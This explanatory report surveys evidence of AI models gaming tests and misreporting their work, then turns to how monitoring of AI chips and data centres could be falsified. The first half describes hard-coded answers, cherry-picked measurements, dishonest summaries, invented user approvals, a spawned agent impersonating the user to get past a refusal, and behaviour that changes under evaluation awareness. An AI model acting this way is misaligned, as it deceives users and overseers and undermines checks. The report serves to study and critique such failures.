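One of the simplest tricks is hard-coding, in which a model writes a test's expected answers into a program instead of making the program work. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card, as quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), reports that in tests designed to detect hard-coding, Claude Opus 4 did it 67% less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 did it 69% less often. These percentages show an improvement but not how often any of the models hard-coded answers.

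Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, used a subtler method. It reran unchanged code in an evaluation to get a better measurement, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on that model's system card. The evidence was an entry in the model's own notes, "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". Each reading was genuine, but keeping only the best one made the code look better than it was. If one run in ten gives a lucky reading, eight more runs have a 57% chance of producing at least one. Anthropic checks every test transcript for cheating, and people reviewed all the runs that got the maximum score.

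Researchers have also tested how models report on work that went badly. Digital Applied (2026) describes one such test from Anthropic's June system card, in which models had to summarise a coding session with failed tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was more likely to present a real bug as a "design decision" than to report it.

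Models still often leave out where an answer came from. In another test, Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solution was already in the files. Mythos 5.1 found the solution, used it and did not tell the user 70.1% of the time. The code may well have worked, so the model's summary misled the user mainly about who had solved the problem.

The most recent results are for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November 2026 and is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the independent evaluator peralice tested it on tasks that tempt models to cheat. It cheated on about 10% of them on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model.

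At first peralice thought that even the 10% was too high, because the model's explanations for some runs flagged as cheating were so convincing that the automatic graders seemed to be wrong. A closer look at the code showed that it used different numbers from the ones the model had reported, and that the difference mattered. On a separate programming task, Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of its work outside the part of the program that the test measured, so the measurement missed that work. These findings are tentative and come from a couple of days' work.

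OpenAI tests whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond what it is authorised to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when run without the usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* criticises what seems to be the same test. The model had to break into a system and bring back a "flag" as proof, but the testers had hidden a second flag in the software running the test, which the model could take instead of breaking in. Astra did not take the second flag, but in at least half of the runs its written reasoning discussed how it would be graded. Astra's zero rate is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if nothing suggested a test.

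### False approvals in real use

Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of its models with an automated system that reviews the records afterwards, including some from test runs. The system found that Fable 5.1 had worked around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised.

In one case, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before the model could delete something, and the model made up a quotation in which the user gave it. In another, a second AI agent refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 started a new agent and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the review and wanted it posted, but a safeguard blocked the command.

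The system also caught the model corrupting a count of how many alerts in a row had gone without a human response. The model had been asked to keep this count, but it reported that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter to zero. Anthropic classes this as erratic behaviour, a category that made up less than 0.001% of outputs.

These rates include only the cases that monitoring detected. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught several recent incidents of other kinds.

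### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's latest figures. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's test transcripts, readings of the model's internal state suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much the model's behaviour changes as a result. In June Anthropic had described the effects on Claude Sonnet 5 as modest. But peralice found a large effect in Fable 5.2 by adding one line to a task, saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the same line lowered Fable 5.1's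 only from 57% to 53%. If the Fable 5.2 result holds beyond that one task, a test the model recognises could understate its cheating almost fivefold. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so clearly recognised them.

### Error, habit or concealment?

A model that misreads an error message and reports success has made an ordinary mistake. A report is false in a stronger sense if the model had the correct information and wrote something else. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, mentions examples of fabrication and skipped checks. Skipping a check is careless, but it becomes false reporting only if the model then claims to have done the check.

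A record that the model doesn't write, such as the outside ledger in the Hearsay study, can show that a report is wrong, but not what information the model was using when it wrote the report. In the alert counter case, the made-up name suggests confusion more than a plan.

Many of the cases need no explanation beyond the way models learn. Training rewards the measurement, so it strengthens whatever produces a good one. Suppose honest work earns the reward on 20% of attempts at a hard task, and altering the test would earn it on 60%. If graders catch a share $q$ of the cheating and simply withhold the reward, honest work pays better only when

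$$0.6(1-q) < 0.2,$$

which means they have to catch more than two-thirds of it.

The computer-use tasks fit this explanation best. Some of them accidentally rewarded password guessing. When Anthropic gave its models new tasks with a login screen and no password, every released Claude model tried to guess one every time. Models also seem to learn that a grader exists. Early in its reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader in most of its long coding episodes, even though the instructions had not mentioned one. But the rate hardly rose during this training, so the model must have picked up the habit earlier.

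Some cases suggest that models conceal conduct they represent as unwanted. Learning from rewards doesn't fully explain this, because a model can use a shortcut and still describe it honestly. The best evidence comes from a tool that turns a model's internal numbers into plain-language descriptions. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, producing two strategies. It reported that "in my runs" the second won decisively, although it couldn't run code. The tool's description at those words was that the model "never actually ran it in the session" and was inventing the experiment.

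This is roughly what the owner of the vault wanted, a reading of information that the AI had left out of its report. But the tool's descriptions could be wrong, and Anthropic mostly used it on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the findings don't show how often the model knowingly fabricates information. In other cases, the model took an action nobody had asked for, and the tool indicated that the model's internal state represented the user as having approved it, which looks more like a mistake than a lie. The invented quotation about deleting data could be either.

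The message sent in the user's name is harder to excuse. Before sending it, the model reasoned that the first agent had refused because a message from another agent doesn't count as consent, and that the new instruction might be taken for the user's own. This is good evidence that the model had the relevant information, although it was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic says its monitoring found no long-running strategic deception, and it does not consider the tool's findings signs of significant misalignment.

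Anthropic reports that its models can sometimes evade monitoring when testers instruct them to, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same of OpenAI's models. This ability is weak evidence that the models evade monitoring unprompted, but it makes a clean monitoring record less reassuring.

Training can reduce concealment, at least in tests. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that researchers trained two OpenAI models to consult written principles against deception before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. A few serious failures remained, and the researchers caution that part of the improvement may have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

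## Could the data used to monitor AI chips and data centres be falsified?

Yes, and US prosecutors say it has already happened. In March 2026 they accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of setting up dummy servers to stand in for real ones already smuggled to China. In AI oversight, the monitored party is a firm or a state, which can control buildings, paperwork and sometimes the local power grid as well as the data.

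Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's, and the US restricts exports of these chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) adds that future international agreements on AI would also need reliable monitoring. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, so knowing where the chips are isn't enough. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that since November 2026 overseas data centres have needed a US licence to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China.

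A government could draw on several kinds of data, all of which somebody could falsify:

| Data | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and shipping papers | Who bought the chips and where they went | Forgery, front companies |
| Chips' replies to location checks | How far away a chip can be at most | A stolen key, a delayed reply |
| Electricity use | Roughly how many chips could be running | Altered meter readings |
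| Network traffic | What data the chips exchange | Traffic on a route nobody monitors |
| Developers' declarations | What they say they trained | Omissions |

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip could report a GPS position, but GPS signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and spoofing them can cost as little as $200. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends timing a signal instead. A server at a known location, called a landmark, exchanges messages with the chip, which proves its identity with a secret key. If the round trip takes a time $t$ and signals travel at speed $v$, the distance $d$ to the chip satisfies

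$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}.$$

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If a chip replies to a signal within 10 milliseconds, the signal and reply together travelled at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the sender. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer than it is, because they can't make light in the fibre go faster.

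IAPS illustrates this with a landmark in Osaka and a chip that is supposed to be in Tokyo. Signals from a Tokyo data centre take 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark and rules out China. If a smuggler has moved the chip to Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the limit rises to 4,848 km. The slower signal no longer rules out China, but it doesn't prove the chip is there, since a chip in Tokyo with a poor connection could be just as slow.

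Slow replies are common because internet traffic takes detours. A round trip for data from Seoul to Shanghai takes about as long as one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times farther away.

The limit also depends on the signal speed the monitor assumes. Radio and laser links carry signals at nearly 300,000 km a second, and if the monitor assumes that speed, the limit rises from 1,000 km to 1,500 km. Nobody can beat the longer limit, but IAPS estimates that using it might cause more than half of checks to fail even when the chip is close to the landmark.

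A monitor can get a tighter distance estimate by allowing for the usual detours in a signal's route, but that estimate can be falsified. If the monitor assumes that signals cover only 100 km a millisecond, it will take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean a distance of 500 km. An owner who leases a direct private cable could reply in that time from 1,000 km away. Methods that estimate a position from several delays can also be manipulated by adding delay. IAPS cites experiments that shifted the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An attacker who controls a third of the landmarks can shift it by about 700 km.

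Using several landmarks only to set maximum distances is safer, because the chip must lie inside every resulting circle. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a trial that used replies from 169 probes to rule out false candidate locations for a rented chip. One probe, registered as being far away, reported a round trip of less than a millisecond, which is physically impossible over that distance. Its registered location was probably wrong.

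Even unfalsified timing data can't distinguish between places that are close together. Gdansk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia are about 100 km apart, so someone could move a chip from one to the other with little change in its reply time.

### Is the key still in the chip?

A timed reply shows where the key is. If the owner can extract the key and put it in a decoy, the decoy can answer from Tokyo while the chip works in Shanghai. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its protection to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that laboratory tools such as focused ion beams might be able to extract the keys.

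One proposal is to identify each chip by tiny manufacturing differences. A program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs slightly from chip to chip. Before sale, someone runs the program on each chip with many random starting numbers and records the results. To check a chip later, a server sends it one of those numbers and compares its answer with the recorded result. Each number is used only once, so an owner can't replay an old answer.

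In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. Nobody has yet shown that the method works among hundreds of thousands of chips, or after years of use and changes in temperature.

The race also takes about 2.9 seconds, which is very long for a distance check. If the owner could run it 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km and back. Tee and Happel recognise this risk. For now, the method seems better at identifying a chip than at locating it.

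Neither method finds a chip that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald note that a delay check can't detect diversion during shipping or storage, before anyone has connected the chip to a network.

### Dummy servers and front companies

According to the Super Micro indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, the smugglers put manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replica servers. During an inspection, one of the defendants pretended to be an assistant from the facility's local law firm. A replica server, like a plywood rocket launcher, has to match only what the observer checks, so an inspector who only counted machines and read their labels could have found everything in order.

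These are prosecutors' allegations, but the remedies are cheap enough to adopt anyway. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet against a list submitted in advance, look for signs that someone has moved a label, and test whether the equipment works. A stronger check would be to switch a chip on and use its key to verify its identity.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports another alleged case, in which the Chinese technology company Huawei used front companies to hide that it was the buyer of more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Nvidia's tracking software would presumably not have helped, since these chips came straight from TSMC.

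Visiting every site is expensive, and video inspections are easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate a convincing live picture. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners at random to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner has diverted 5% of its chips, 60 requests have a

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.5% are missing, the chance is 26%. The deadline also matters, because two days may be long enough to fly a chip back from another country. Embassy staff would have to watch for replicas and swapped serial numbers too.

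Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China.

### Chip-tracking law and Nvidia's software

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act a week after the Super Micro indictment, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported. Shortly before the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott was the only lawmaker whose approval was still needed to add the act to the annual defence bill. The act was not yet law on 4 December.

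The act may not require signal timing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft would accept facility inspections, company attestations or location signals. Attestations are the easiest of the three to falsify because the government would be relying on the company's own word.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Developers have already built a basic prototype of the delay check for Nvidia's H100 chips, so it is hard to argue that the simple version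 is infeasible.

Other objections are about trust and practicality. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes Nvidia's concern that it could lose sales if overseas customers suspect its chips contain trackers or back doors. The Chinese government also opposes location checks. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that location tracking doesn't fit how companies build, deploy and move chips.

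In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own tracking software as an optional service for monitoring the health of chips. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US to use the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips.

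EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes how Nvidia estimates a GPU's location from signal delay and telemetry. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, this estimate is about as precise as locating a computer by its internet address, which may be enough to tell Japan from Brazil but not Gdansk from Kaliningrad.

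Nvidia says that a small program on the customer's own computer sends the telemetry. Like an AI agent's log, this telemetry is vulnerable because the monitored party controls the machine that reports on it. A reply signed by the chip itself should be harder to forge than the rest of the telemetry. Nvidia has published the program's code for auditing, which should reassure customers who worry about spying but also lets smugglers see what the program measures.

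Nvidia also has a commercial interest in not finding many smugglers among its customers. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends that a government-certified third party run the servers that check chips' locations. It concludes that such a system is affordable and would give inspectors useful leads, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

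### What is the data centre computing?

A location check can't show whether a data centre is training a model that an agreement forbids. Electricity use gives a rough limit on the amount of computing. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, then 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts, and a site that uses 50 megawatts can't be running them all. But electricity use doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

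*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys ways to learn more, such as comparing the computing a site could have done with the work its owner declares. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 6 million, the owner has to explain the other 1.2 million.

The owner could hide the difference by understating how efficiently the chips worked. Suppose it declares that a training run used all 7.2 million chip-hours at 30% of the chips' maximum speed, when the chips actually ran at 40%. The run then needed only 5.4 million chip-hours, which leaves 1.8 million for secret work.

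Re-running part of the declared work could expose this. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model. A monitor could pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training between them, and check both the result and the time it took. This tests whether the declared work is genuine but can't detect undeclared work. An AI agent's signed log has the same limitation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes looking for undeclared work with devices that tap the connections between servers and record random samples of the data. Analysts would compare the samples with the code the owner says it ran. As with Simmons's seismic sensors, both sides would inspect the taps, because the monitor fears tampering and the host fears spying. The taps would miss data that travels by another route, so the monitor would also have to check that no other large connection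 exists. Tapping each chip's links to memory or to other chips would reveal more but be very difficult.

A more ambitious idea is to attach a secure processor to every AI chip to enforce agreed rules. The survey of verification methods warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling old, vulnerable software is probably too weak for this, so manufacturers might have to make new chips.

The delay and fingerprint trials tested the identity and location of chips, not what the chips were computing. These trials are weak evidence that the taps or secure processors would withstand an owner trying to defeat them.

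### Deceiving a monitor on a large scale

Hiding 100,000 chips is much harder than hiding one, because each missing chip needs a decoy that responds quickly from the right place, and the hidden chips still need power and cooling. IAPS argues that even someone who doesn't mind being caught would have to build the deception, keep it running and repair it when it failed. A single mistake could reveal the scheme, as happened when the Tivy Gold's track jumped from its false position to the dock at Taman.

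Avellar and Grunewald also argue for combining methods, with delay checks running all the time and inspections wherever something looks wrong. They estimate that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the chip software. Both sums are small compared with the profits of the large chipmakers.

A state has many more ways to deceive than a smuggler does. It can take over landmarks on its own territory, order the power company to alter meter readings, and give its laboratories years to extract a key. The private cable that would undermine a loose distance estimate is also cheap. IAPS estimates that one between Gdansk and Kaliningrad would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. A state can also refuse to let inspectors in.

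It can also use undeclared data centres whose chips don't respond to any landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald note that nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme partly because they relied so heavily on inspecting particular facilities.

The physical limits are therefore probably most useful against firms in countries that cooperate with the monitor, where the firm controls its building but not the power grid or the customs office. Against a state, taps and re-running are effective only at sites the monitor knows about. Satellites could photograph the large electrical and cooling equipment that a secret 150-megawatt site would need, but the pictures would not show which model the chips were training.
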